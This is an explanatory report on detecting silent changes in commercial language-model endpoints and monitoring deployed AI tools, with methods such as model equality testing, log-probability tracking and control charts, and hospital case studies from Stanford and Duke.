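*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) drew wide attention to the problem by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that passed their tests without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

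Programming results fell because the June version added marks that make text display as code, and the automatic judge rejected them. With the extra text removed, the June version passed 70% of the problems and the March version 52%, so the newer model was better at programming. But software that ran the raw output would still have broken.

The result on prime numbers is harder to interpret. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor criticised an early version of the study for testing only primes. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite". On a test made up only of primes, that change in the usual guess looks like a collapse in ability.

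Chen and colleagues later included 500 composite numbers and still found the fall. This is compatible with the critics' result, because the critics had excluded numbers with small factors. Randomly chosen composite numbers are often even, and the March version could recognise those as composite.

The June version also no longer wrote out its reasoning when told to, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without an instruction to reason, the March version scored only 59.6%, so the missing reasoning could account for about three quarters of the fall. A different instruction might have reversed this change in behaviour. The study compared two dated versions that customers could choose between, so it is evidence that versions differ, but not that a pinned version changed.

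### Rerunning a scored test set

The most direct way to detect a change is to send the model the same tasks at regular intervals, with the same settings, and mark the answers with the same grader. This needs only the model's text output, and it measures what the institute cares about.

Researchers should compare results task by task, because gains and losses can cancel out in an average. Between March and June 2023, GPT-4's accuracy on a US medical exam fell by only about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. To test for such changes, Chauvin and colleagues asked a model 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, ten times each, on two occasions. They then measured the absolute change in accuracy on each question and averaged these changes. At their prices of $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, one such test costs about 75 cents.

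Frequent tests can become expensive. DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The invented institute can afford a weekly test. If each of its 600 relevant abstracts takes 1,500 tokens, including the instructions, a run costs about $2.70, or about $140 a year.

However, a scored test set is poor at detecting small changes. As the Claude Code case showed, an institute needs about 600 tasks to detect a three-point drop reliably. On most tasks, the model also scores one answer far above the others, so a small shift in those scores doesn't change its answer.

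### Model equality testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to test whether two sets of outputs come from the same probability distribution, without marking them as right or wrong. One set comes from the endpoint. The other is a reference, which can be the endpoint's own earlier outputs or, for an open-weight model, outputs from running the released weights on a trusted machine.

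In their main experiment, they asked for continuations of 25 fragments of Wikipedia text, with an average of ten continuations per fragment from each source. Each continuation had at most 50 tokens, and the temperature was 1. For every pair of continuations of the same fragment, they counted the positions at which the tokens matched. Leaving out a scaling step, the distance between the two sets is

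distance = average matches within the reference + average matches within the endpoint's set − 2 × average matches between the sets

Suppose two continuations from the reference match at 12 positions on average, two from the endpoint match at 14, and one from the reference matches one from the endpoint at 9. The distance is 12 + 14 − (2 × 9), or 8. If both sets came from the same distribution, the three averages would be about equal and the distance close to zero. To check whether chance could explain a distance of 8, the tester pools the continuations, splits them at random into two new sets, recalculates the distance, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits with a distance of at least 8.

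At a false alarm rate of 5%, the test detected a median of 77.4% of changes such as quantization and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made). It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit parameters. When Gao and colleagues compared characters instead of tokens, which is necessary when an endpoint returns only text, the test detected every swap between unrelated models. It detected some swaps within the Llama family about 75% of the time.

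*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports less encouraging results. The test caught fewer than 20% of cases in which a smaller model had been quantized, and usually close to 5%, the rate expected from false alarms alone. Before relying on the test, an institute should therefore try it on a change the institute has made itself, such as switching to a quantized copy.

False alarms can also occur when the reference comes from a source other than the endpoint being tested. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers serve the same model in different ways, and *AgentProv* (2026) found that a provider's hidden instructions can make text-based tests wrongly indicate that it has substituted a model. If the institute only wants to know whether something has changed, it can avoid this problem by using the endpoint's own past outputs as the reference.

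Leshin and colleagues built their Stability Monitor on that comparison. It sends 800 very short requests every few hours and compares the answers with a baseline, adding up the evidence from successive comparisons. In controlled trials, it detected a new model family, version, serving program or precision at the next comparison. A cut in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 comparisons to detect.

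### Tracking the log probabilities of one token

Some endpoints return the chosen token along with the logarithms of the highest token probabilities, typically the top 5 to 20. These give much more information than the token alone, because they can shift long before the chosen token changes.

Chauvin and colleagues send a single letter, "x", and request one token of output with its log probabilities. These values vary slightly between requests even when nothing has changed, so they average each token's value over several requests, ten in their controlled tests. They then find the absolute difference between each token's old and new averages, and take the mean of these differences over all the tokens. If one token's average moves from −0.10 to −0.14 and another's from −2.40 to −2.10, the result is (0.04 + 0.30) / 2, or 0.17. Random splits again show how often chance would produce a difference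 that large.

To measure sensitivity, they made 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models by training them slightly further, adding noise to their parameters or removing some of the parameters. Their method reliably detected the removal of about one parameter in 1,000. With the algebra questions, about one in 16 had to be removed before the change could be reliably detected, and with model equality testing, half did. None of the methods was good at detecting LoRA, a form of extra training that alters a model very little.

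The main limitation is that many endpoints do not return log probabilities. Of the 710 that Chauvin and colleagues reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 23% did. Providers can also make the method more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers reached them through OpenRouter, though not through OpenAI's own interface.

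### B3IT and near-ties

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) avoid this limitation in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* with B3IT, which needs only the first token of the answer. It relies on inputs for which two possible next tokens are almost equally likely.

Suppose a model must choose between tokens A and B. In a near-tie, their scores are equal. On an easy question, A's score is 4.60 higher, which gives it a 99% chance at temperature 1. The provider then makes a tiny change that raises A's score by 0.02 on both inputs:

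| Input | Chance of A at temperature 1 | Chance of A at temperature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Near-tie, before | 50% | 50% |
| Near-tie, after | 50.5% | 88% |
| Easy question, before | 99.00% | 100% |
| Easy question, after | 99.02% | 100% |

At temperature 1, a tester would need more than 150,000 answers from each version to detect the shift in the near-tie reliably. At temperature 0.01, about 20 are enough, because dividing by the temperature turns a difference of 0.02 into one of 2. On the easy question, no number of answers would reveal the shift at the low temperature, because the model answers A every time both before and after the change.

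At temperature zero, small rounding differences between batches break the tie between A and B. If these differences move the gap between the two scores by up to 0.01 in either direction, the model sometimes outputs A and sometimes B. After the change, A's score is always at least 0.01 higher than B's, so the model always outputs A.

B3IT finds near-ties by sending random one-token inputs three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most endpoints. B3IT then records 50 answers to each of five such inputs as a baseline, and every later check collects three new answers to each input.

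Using several inputs reduces false alarms. If the model is equally likely to answer A or B, its three answers to one input will all be the same in a quarter of checks, even when nothing has changed. With five inputs, this happens on all of them in only one check in 1,024.

The next table compares the methods by AUC, the chance that a changed model gets a higher test result than an unchanged one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

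| Method | Access needed | Cost of hourly sampling for a year | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun of 100 algebra questions | Text | $332 | 0.88 |
| Model equality testing | Text | $146 | 0.67 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| B3IT | First token, at a temperature of or near zero | $2.20 | 0.90 |

The results in the first three rows come from the 290 altered models. B3IT was tested on a different set, so its AUC is only roughly comparable. The costs assume that each question or input gets one answer an hour with the first three methods and three an hour with B3IT. Model equality testing scores poorly here partly because many of the changes were far smaller than those it was designed to detect.

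B3IT doesn't work on every endpoint. The team searched 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one near-tie on 78% of them. They could not test two Amazon endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because this also hides the first token of the output. B3IT also doesn't work on Anthropic's latest interface, where customers can't set the temperature. Near-ties are specific to a model, so the search may have to start again after the model changes.

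### Audits of commercial endpoints

Researchers have used all three of the newer methods on endpoints that anyone can buy access to:

| Audit | Period | Endpoints | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, model equality testing | Summer 2024 | 31 | 11 differed from the parameters Meta had released |
| Chauvin and colleagues, log probabilities | More than four months in 2025 | 189 | 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints |
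| Chauvin and colleagues, B3IT | 23 days | 53 | 8 lasting changes |

The first audit looked for differences from a reference, and the other two looked for changes over time. Gao and colleagues tested four Llama models at nine companies and counted an endpoint as faithful if it matched the original model at either of two common precisions. Some endpoints differed greatly from the original. For example, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

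In the log-probability audit, 34 of the 37 suspected changes affected open-weight models. Customers who choose an open-weight model for its stability get that stability only if they control the machine it runs on. The audit found no changes on the 19 OpenAI endpoints in a combined 6.9 years of observation, but by the rule of three, that is still consistent with each endpoint changing once every two or three years.

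The team found an average of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, a four-month review has about a one in four chance of encountering at least one suspected change. The team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

Only one of the eight changes found with B3IT has been directly confirmed. Together AI's public list of changes shows that the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion. For most of the other alarms, nobody outside the companies knows what happened, so researchers can't tell from these audits how many alarms were false or how many changes were missed.

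Stability also varies between hosts of the same model. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged a change in Kimi K2 in almost every comparison on DeepInfra, but in none on the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer.

### From an alarm to a decision

A detected change does not necessarily mean a loss of quality. Gao and colleagues compared their distance measure with accuracy on programming tasks and found only a moderate relationship (R² = 0.39). Some pairs of endpoints produced very different text but were about equally accurate, often because both were nearly always wrong. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably superficial, since the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

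Quality can also fall without triggering an alarm. A fault that affects only long documents may not change the first token of a reply to "x". The changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 would not have shown up in a check of the endpoint either, because the endpoint had not changed.

Suppose a daily check signals a change in the model behind the hypothetical review assistant. Someone at the institute should first repeat the check and look through the institute's own list of changes, in case a colleague altered a setting. If the alarm persists, the institute reruns its task tests a few times and compares the results with those saved at release, abstract by abstract and value by value.

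Screening should stop while the tests run, because nobody reads the abstracts that the assistant excludes. Pausing extraction is less urgent because a person checks every effect estimate. However, that check is enough only while the assistant's error rate stays below 5%.

Meanwhile, the institute should send the provider the times of the last normal check and the first abnormal one, the exact requests and settings, and example outputs. It may get an answer like Parasail's, but it shouldn't wait for one before making the decision.

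If the system still meets its requirements, the institute can keep using it, record a new baseline, and note the date for the review's methods section. If it doesn't, the institute can switch to another pinned version or, for an open-weight model, to another host or its own machines. Any replacement needs a regression test before staff use it. If no alternative passes, people do the work until one does. In the meantime, the outputs produced since the last normal check are suspect. With daily checks, that is usually about one day's work.

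### What suits a small group and a large service

A small research group with one endpoint should start with the scored test set. The group already has one from the release decision and can interpret the results with statistical methods it has used before. It can afford to run the test set at the start and end of each review, and weekly in between. But if the model changes between runs, up to a week's work may need checking.

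Daily log-probability tracking or B3IT can shorten that period with almost no usage fees. The code for both is public, so a group mainly needs somebody with the time and skill to set it up and respond to alarms. If the endpoint returns log probabilities, tracking them is simpler than B3IT because the group doesn't have to search for near-ties.

Model equality testing is more useful to a small group for an occasional question, such as whether a new host serves the same open-weight model as the old one. A test takes a few hundred requests, and no single audit by Gao and colleagues cost more than a dollar.

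Groups that buy access through a relay, a company that resells other companies' models, need a different test. A dishonest relay can make money by answering with a cheaper model, and *KBF* (2026) points out that relays change their suppliers too often for a stable baseline. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the relay with a trusted endpoint. The test repeatedly asks both to pick from a short list, such as numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. An audit takes 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048, but it can also flag a relay that serves the right model with altered settings.

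A large service with many endpoints can check them every hour, but its main problem is false alarms. With 50 endpoints and a 5% false alarm rate, hourly checks would produce 60 false alarms a day, and staff would soon ignore them. In their log-probability audit, Chauvin and colleagues therefore reported a change only when the test result was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. In the B3IT audit, a change had to last at least four days to count. The four-day rule suits research on endpoints better than a service trying to react within hours. Such a service could instead run the task tests automatically after each alarm.

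A large service also has reason to include real tasks in its checks, because a provider could recognise an unusual request, such as a lone "x", and treat it differently. The service may have enough bargaining power to get a contract that guarantees access to log probabilities and advance notice of changes.

Both should read the provider's terms first. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers either explicitly restrict benchmarking or forbid competing uses in wording that could cover it. A literature tool's private checks are unlikely to be a target of such clauses, but publishing the results might be.

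## Monitoring the system in use

The system around a model can get worse even when daily checks on the provider's endpoint all pass. For example, staff may bring new kinds of papers, a journal may change the layout of its tables, or a busy reviewer may stop opening the PDF files. An organisation can find such problems only by measuring how well the system performs on real work.

### NIST's survey of monitoring

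NIST published AI 800-4, a report on monitoring AI systems after release, on March 9, 2026. For this report, Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025 with more than 200 participants from government, industry and universities, and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted the material into six categories of monitoring. Security, compliance and large-scale impacts on people matter less for a literature tool than the other three:

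| Category | Question | Example for the invented review assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of extracted values that are wrong |
| Operations | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Timeouts, and files the PDF converter can't open |
| Human factors | How do people and the system work together? | Share of values that reviewers confirm without opening the paper |

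The report mainly lists obstacles and prescribes no methods. The most basic is that live work comes without reference answers, so nobody can score it automatically. Many organisations also haven't measured a baseline or decided how large a deviation should prompt action. Workshop participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale and what to do after detecting an anomaly. Logs are often scattered across separate infrastructure, and computing and qualified staff are expensive. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, so practitioners may be running into problems that researchers haven't studied much.

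How often to monitor is still an open question. "Does continuous really mean continuous?" one participant asked. For an institute, the right frequency depends on how much work the system does and how much harm builds up between checks. The hypothetical institute already has a baseline and limits from its release decision, but still needs experts to supply reference answers for a sample of live work.

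### What to log, and what each signal can show

A log entry should contain enough information to reconstruct the request later. For the invented assistant, it should include the time, the project, the input file, the full output, the model name the provider returned, and the versions of the instructions, settings and converter. It should also record how long each step took, any errors or retries, and what the reviewer did with the result. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) warns that without such records, failures can spread quickly and silently through a study.

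When several tools each keep their own log, someone has to match the entries afterwards. Stanford HAI's *How to build a safe secure medical AI platform* describes a simpler setup in which every request to any provider's model passes through one gateway on the hospital's own machines.

| Signal | What a change can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Response times and error codes | An overloaded provider, a failing search tool | Fast answers that are wrong |
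| Input mix | New topics, languages, file types or users | Whether the system handles them well |
| Refusals and "not reported" answers | A new safety filter, papers cut short by the converter | Guesses at values the paper doesn't report |
| Format failures | A changed model or instruction | Wrong values in the right format |
| Reviewers' corrections | Errors that people notice | Errors that people accept |
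| Complaints and ratings | Serious failures, new kinds of problem | Faults users can't see, such as wrongly excluded abstracts |
| Expert review of a random sample | The error rate | Rare errors |

Software can collect the first four signals for every request with almost no overhead. It can also count how many abstracts the assistant passes. If that number falls from 150 per 1,000 to 100, either the searches or the assistant has changed.

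The number of corrections depends on the checker as much as on the assistant, so it is an imperfect measure of errors, even though it seems to require no extra work to collect. If 3% of values are wrong and the checker catches 80% of them, people correct 2.4% of all values. If the error rate doubles to 6% and the checker, under a heavier workload, catches only 40% of the errors, people still correct 2.4%.

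Users accept many bad outputs. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a tool used in 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them. In 67 of those cases, the recommendation appeared in the final notes. Counting only the advice that clinicians removed would therefore have missed more than half of the harmful cases.

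Ratings are even scarcer. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026), users at an academic medical centre gave a thumbs up or thumbs down to only 1,196 of 74,729 interactions. Junior doctors used the system often but rarely rated it, whereas nurses rated it much more, so the average rating can change just because different people are using the system. Users may also reject a correct answer because they dislike its style. A form with preset reasons helps to distinguish these rejections from reports of errors. The hospital system in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* asks users for a score from 1 to 10 and offers reasons such as hallucination, irrelevance and omission.

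Some human-factors signals come from what people do rather than what they report. Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco, presented the university's monitoring platform, which covers automation bias (trusting a tool's output too readily) and the loss of skills. The invented institute could log the share of values for which the reviewer opened the paper before confirming. If that share falls from 95% to 60%, the institute should no longer assume that its checker catches four errors in five.

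### Monitoring at Stanford and Duke

Hospitals have published the most detailed accounts of monitoring language models in daily use. Stanford Medicine built ChatEHR, which lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) divides Stanford's monitoring into system integrity, performance and impact. Each plan specifies the metrics, when to review them, who must act if they change, and what that person should do.

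Stanford uses ChatEHR for seven fixed tasks, such as finding patients who could move to another unit. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team builds sets of cases for these tasks, with answers agreed by clinicians. The team reruns a set whenever the model behind the task changes. From time to time, it also extracts some of the same patients' data again, which can expose retrieval faults unrelated to the model.

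Users can ask anything in the chat interface, so no fixed test set covers their work. The team sorts the logged questions by task and measures quality on the most common task, which is writing summaries. Between September 9 and December 1, 2025, it sampled 10% of conversations, which contained 719 summaries. An automated fact-checking method found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary. Of these, 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it. In a pilot that July, the average was 2.49.

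Only about 5% of users gave feedback, and 72.6% of the ratings for summaries of a patient's history were positive. Stanford would have had little idea how many claims were wrong if it had relied on ratings. The figure of 2.33 is also uncertain, because an automated checker makes errors that need correcting, as described earlier.

Stanford also times each step separately. Most answers arrived in under 20 seconds, but answers for large records took up to 50. About two thirds of that time went to assembling the record, so a faster model would not have helped much.

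Duke University's health system runs a similar tool, Scout, which attaches a source to every claim. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, analysed 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users over 11 months. The median response took 39.9 seconds, but one in ten took more than 153, so a dashboard that showed only the median would have hidden the long waits. The log also needed checking, and the team removed 1,706 of its 82,171 records, mostly because they were duplicates or their columns seemed misaligned.

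Duke's experts found a fault that none of the automatic signals would have detected. In April 2026, clinicians evaluating a task for writing discharge summaries noticed that the model sometimes misread descriptions of doses and added them up incorrectly. The results looked plausible, and only people who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the mistake. Duke changed the task to copy medication details word for word, and later added this rule to the instructions for all users.

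In testing the next month, Duke found a different fault that could have let Scout answer without any supporting evidence. This prompted Duke to build an error-reporting form into the tool, because sorting informal messages had become too slow. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that they do not have a complete record of incidents, so nobody can calculate what share of Scout's faults this programme caught.

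Such programmes need staff as well as software. In Scientific American, Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, asked whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%. A small institute without a team like Stanford's can still follow its practice of assigning a person and an action to each metric.

### When the inputs change

Duke's nurses asked Scout for a judgement or calculation in 43.4% of their tasks, while senior doctors mostly asked for summaries. If many more nurses started using Scout, the mix of tasks would change even if each person used it as before, and the test results from release might no longer apply.

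Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, recommend testing separately whether the inputs have changed and whether performance has fallen. They write about predictive models, not language models, but tests on inputs need only numbers that describe the inputs, such as the length of each paper.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two sets of such numbers. For every possible length, it takes the share of papers in each set that are no longer than that, and then finds the largest gap between the two shares. Suppose 40% of the first 500 papers that the invented assistant processed had at most ten pages, but only 25% of the latest 300 do, and no other length gives a bigger gap. The gap is 0.15. If nothing had changed, a gap larger than

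1.36 × √((500 + 300) / (500 × 300)) = 0.10

would occur in about 5% of comparisons, so the papers have probably become longer. A chi-square test does the same job for categories such as language or file type. For whole texts, testers can use maximum mean discrepancy, the kind of distance that model equality testing applies to outputs.

A change in inputs does not always mean more errors. If papers get longer but the assistant reads them equally well, the error rate stays the same. Suppose the assistant gets 2% of values wrong in ordinary papers and 12% in scans. With 10% scans, the overall error rate is 3%. The test would flag either a doubling in the share of scans, which raises the error rate to 4%, or the disappearance of scans, which lowers it to 2%.

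Errors can also increase even if the inputs stay the same. If reviewers start counting trials in teenagers as relevant, the same abstracts need different decisions. Statisticians call this concept drift, and no test on the abstracts alone can detect it.

With enough data, these tests flag trivial changes. If each set contained 10,000 papers, a gap of 0.02 would be statistically significant. An institute that tests 20 features every month at a 5% false alarm rate should also expect one false alarm a month. It is better to use these tests to decide what experts should read next. If Portuguese papers start to arrive, experts can check 50 values from them before anyone decides whether to stop using the assistant for Portuguese papers.

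### A control chart for extracted values

A control chart plots a measurement over time against a limit, and someone investigates when a result reaches that limit. In the invented example, experts check 200 randomly chosen values each week from the assistant's extractions, before any reviewer corrects them. At three minutes per value, this takes ten hours.

At the baseline error rate of 3%, the experts find six wrong values in an average week. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.03 × 0.97), or 2.4, so eight or nine errors would not be unusual. The institute sets its alarm at 12 errors. While the true rate stays at 3%, the chance of 12 or more is 1.8% a week, or about one false alarm a year.

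If the error rate doubles to 6%, the chance of an alarm is 54% each week and 90% within three weeks. That rate is above 5%, the point at which checking no longer keeps effect estimates within their limit. If the assistant extracts 1,000 values a week, each week of delay produces about 30 more wrong values than the baseline rate would.

Other limits and sample sizes give different results:

| Values checked a week | Expert hours | Alarm at | False alarms a year | Chance each week of catching a doubling |
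|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 7 errors | 1.6 | 39% |
| 200 | 10 | 11 errors | 2.1 | 66% |
| 200 | 10 | 12 errors | 1.0 | 54% |
| 200 | 10 | 14 errors | 0.2 | 32% |
| 400 | 20 | 20 errors | 1.0 | 83% |

With 200 values a week, the institute can detect a doubling sooner only by accepting more false alarms. To improve one without worsening the other, it has to check more values. The traditional limit on control charts is three standard deviations above the average, which here means an alarm at 14. That limit suits a factory where stopping the line is expensive, but investigating an alarm at a small institute may take only a morning.

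These figures assume that errors are independent and that the baseline is right. If errors always came in pairs from the same paper, an alarm at 12 would go off falsely about four times a year, so the experts should spread their sample over as many papers as possible. If the true error rate had been 4% all along, the alarm would go off about every nine weeks even if the system hadn't changed. The institute can use the first couple of months after release to measure the baseline more precisely.

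If a model does some of the marking, a rise in errors may come from the grader rather than the system being monitored. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends telling the two apart by having the grader re-mark a fixed set of expert-marked cases and having experts review new ones.

### Adding up evidence over several weeks

A weekly limit ignores what happened in earlier weeks. Three weeks with 10 or 11 errors each would be strong evidence of a problem, but none of them reaches 12. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the excess. The institute chooses a reference value between the normal count and the count it wants to detect, here 8, and updates the total each week:

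new total = old total + errors this week − 8, or zero if that is negative

Suppose the alarm is set at a total of 8, and there are 10, 11, 9 and 11 errors in four successive weeks. The total rises to 2, 5, 6 and then 9, so the alarm goes off in the fourth week.

A running total helps most when the rise is small and false alarms must be rare. With a weekly limit of 14, a false alarm occurs about once in six years, but a rise from 3% to 4.5% takes an average of 14 weeks to detect. The running total above gives slightly fewer false alarms and detects the same rise in about seven weeks. If the institute can tolerate roughly one false alarm a year, it can lower both limits, and the running total then detects the rise less than a week sooner than the weekly limit. Dolin and colleagues also cite work that uses CUSUM charts to track changes in the inputs to medical AI.

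A small institute might start with the weekly limit, which is easier to explain to colleagues, and add the running total once it has a few months of data.

### Errors too rare for a random sample

Neither chart works for relevant abstracts that the invented assistant wrongly excludes, because they are too rare. Of the 850 abstracts it excludes from a batch of 1,000, only about 1.5 are relevant. A random sample of 200 exclusions would contain none of these about 70% of the time, and still about half the time if the assistant started to miss twice as many. A reviewer would have to read nearly 570 excluded abstracts, on average, to find one that is relevant.

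The institute can instead plant abstracts that experts already know to be relevant. These can come from studies that reviewers knew about before the search, or from recently finished reviews, in which case they are sent with those reviews' criteria. The planted abstracts go through the same software as the real ones, and someone removes them from the results afterwards. If the institute plants 100 a month, it should expect about three to be missed. An alarm set to go off at seven or more misses in a month would give a false alarm about once in three years. If the miss rate doubled, the alarm would have a 39% chance of catching the change each month.

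Planted abstracts give a misleading result if they are easier to screen than the real ones. Reviewers tend to know the famous studies, whose abstracts may be clearer and may have been in the model's training data. The institute should include obscure studies, especially those that reviewers found only by checking reference lists. It should also check whether the assistant had seen and excluded each of those studies, since every such case is a real miss that takes no extra work to find.

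Another remedy is for people to read the exclusions that came closest to passing. The assistant can identify these by giving each abstract a relevance score or by screening it several times. If the closest 100 of the 850 exclusions contain two thirds of the misses, reading them will turn up an average of one missed study per batch, compared with 0.18 for a random 100.

The assumption that borderline cases contain most of the misses needs testing. Unell and colleagues trained a simple model to predict which answers users would reject, based on the question, the user's job and department, and the language model used. Given a rejected answer and an accepted one, the simple model ranked the rejected one as riskier 72% of the time. That is good enough to help experts decide which answers to check first, but they still need a random sample to find errors that nobody predicted.

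A German chatbot for people with Parkinson's disease shows why experts should also sample outputs that an automatic check has approved. In *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease*, Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026) had a separate model rate all 2,035 conversations from the chatbot's first 129 days, and it rated 1,803 as good. Experts confirmed five critical failures among the conversations that the model or users had flagged. They then read a random 100 of the 1,803 and found four more, including a wrong drug recommendation. The 95% interval for that 4% rate, 1.6% to 9.8%, implies between about 29 and 177 critical failures among the 1,803.

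Each month, the model rated between 86% and 90% of conversations as good, with no significant change. These stable ratings are not evidence about errors the model could not recognise.

A representative sample matters less when the purpose of a review is to discover new kinds of failure. For *MATRI* (2026), a maternal health assistant, the team filtered out greetings and duplicates each week and looked for recurring problems, such as missed emergencies and lost context. They did not use these reviews to estimate an overall error rate, which was sensible because the reviewers kept changing what they looked for.

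### Privacy, and who may read the logs

A complete log brings together material that an organisation would otherwise keep apart. The invented institute's log might contain unpublished results, a manuscript a colleague is reviewing in confidence, and patient records that somebody pasted in. A leak could do more harm than many of the errors the log helps to find.

The institute can limit this risk by keeping technical data, such as times and error codes, for every request, but storing the full text only for a random sample and for outputs that enter a dataset. It can restrict who reads the text and delete it after a fixed period, unless a published result depends on it. Running the model in-house keeps the text away from outside providers. In *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026), a hospital did this for 22 radiologists and detected no outside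 connections in seven days of monitoring. The institute still has to protect an in-house log from curious colleagues.

Removing names is often not enough to keep users anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that times and details of activity can identify a user even when the identifier reveals nothing. For example, if a log shows questions about sleep disorders in teenagers, everyone at a small institute may know who asked them.

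Summaries can hide more about individual users. A model describes each request in general terms, software groups similar descriptions, and staff see only the groups that contain enough people. Anthropic's Clio, a tool for studying how people use its models, reports patterns of use in a similar way. Its developers describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. If the hypothetical institute has 40 users and shows only groups of at least ten, it can't see any use shared by fewer than a quarter of them, and unexpected uses are most likely to begin in these small groups. Summaries also can't show whether a sample size is correct, so they can help monitor the input mix but not measure errors.

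When Duke used a model to classify Scout's tasks, it sent the model only the text of each request, without the patient's chart, the response or the user's identifier. That is a reasonable compromise for finding out what people use a tool for, although users can type private details into their requests.

Organisations disagree about how closely they may watch their own users. Duke links every task to a user, so it can find the people affected by a fault. Its users acknowledge an agreement that Duke will log their use for safety monitoring, quality improvement and product development, and may contact them about studies.

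The German team, by contrast, chose to store no direct identifiers, so nobody could contact a chatbot user who had written about suicide and received no emergency information. After discovering this case, the team reconsidered the design but kept it because anonymity makes people more willing to raise sensitive subjects.

Research staff have their own reasons to object. Logs can reveal half-formed hypotheses, which may be embarrassing or valuable, and employers could use a record of working hours to measure productivity. If people expect managers to read everything, some will switch to personal accounts, which Rao and colleagues identify as a blind spot for employers. Similarly, when Duke restricted who could write reusable tasks, users developed them in personal documents outside its oversight.

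The institute has the strongest reason to read a literature tool's outputs when they go into published research, because others will rely on them. It could link each of those outputs to a project instead of a person, let a small quality team read a random sample, and forbid the use of logs in performance reviews. Brainstorming needs much less scrutiny, so counting requests and errors may be enough. Staff should know these rules before they first use the tool. Local employment and data protection law may restrict monitoring further.

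## Responding to failures and correcting affected research

When monitoring reveals a fault, somebody has to stop it from doing more damage and then find the results it has already affected. Much of the guidance on incidents is about attacks. For example, NIST's standard guide to incident response, revised in 2025, is for cybersecurity incidents (Nelson, 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*). But *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) discusses 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, and 95% of them involved no attacker. Although those incidents predate today's language models, research tools can also fail without an attacker, as when a PDF converter drops minus signs.

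### From alarm to repair

To confirm the fault, the team first saves the logs and outputs before anyone changes a setting, then repeats the failing case several times. Someone should also check the original paper, in case the error is in the reference answer.

A fault's severity depends on how many outputs it affects, whether a user would notice it, and where those outputs have gone. If the hypothetical review assistant reverses the sign of one effect estimate in a hundred, that is far worse than if it crashes for a day, even though only the crash makes staff lose time.

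The team should then limit the harm without waiting to find the cause. Rolling back works if the fault came with a change that the institute controls. Extra human checks can contain a fault in extraction, but the owner should switch screening off if it has a serious fault.

To find the cause, the team looks for the smallest difference between a case that works and one that fails. It can send the same abstract to the model directly and then through the institute's software, or compare the date of the first bad output with the dated list of changes. After the repair, it reruns the failing cases and then the whole regression test.

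The team needs to tell users about the fault as soon as it is confirmed, and again when its extent is known. Each notice should give the dates, the kind of output affected and what to do about it, because a researcher with a half-finished dataset can't act on a notice that "an accuracy issue has been resolved".

Finally, the failing cases and some similar cases not used in the repair go into the test set, labelled separately from the random sample.

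### Anthropic's three faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how the company responded to faults that its tests had missed. In early August 2025, users began to complain about Claude's answers, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and found three separate faults in the software and servers that run its models.

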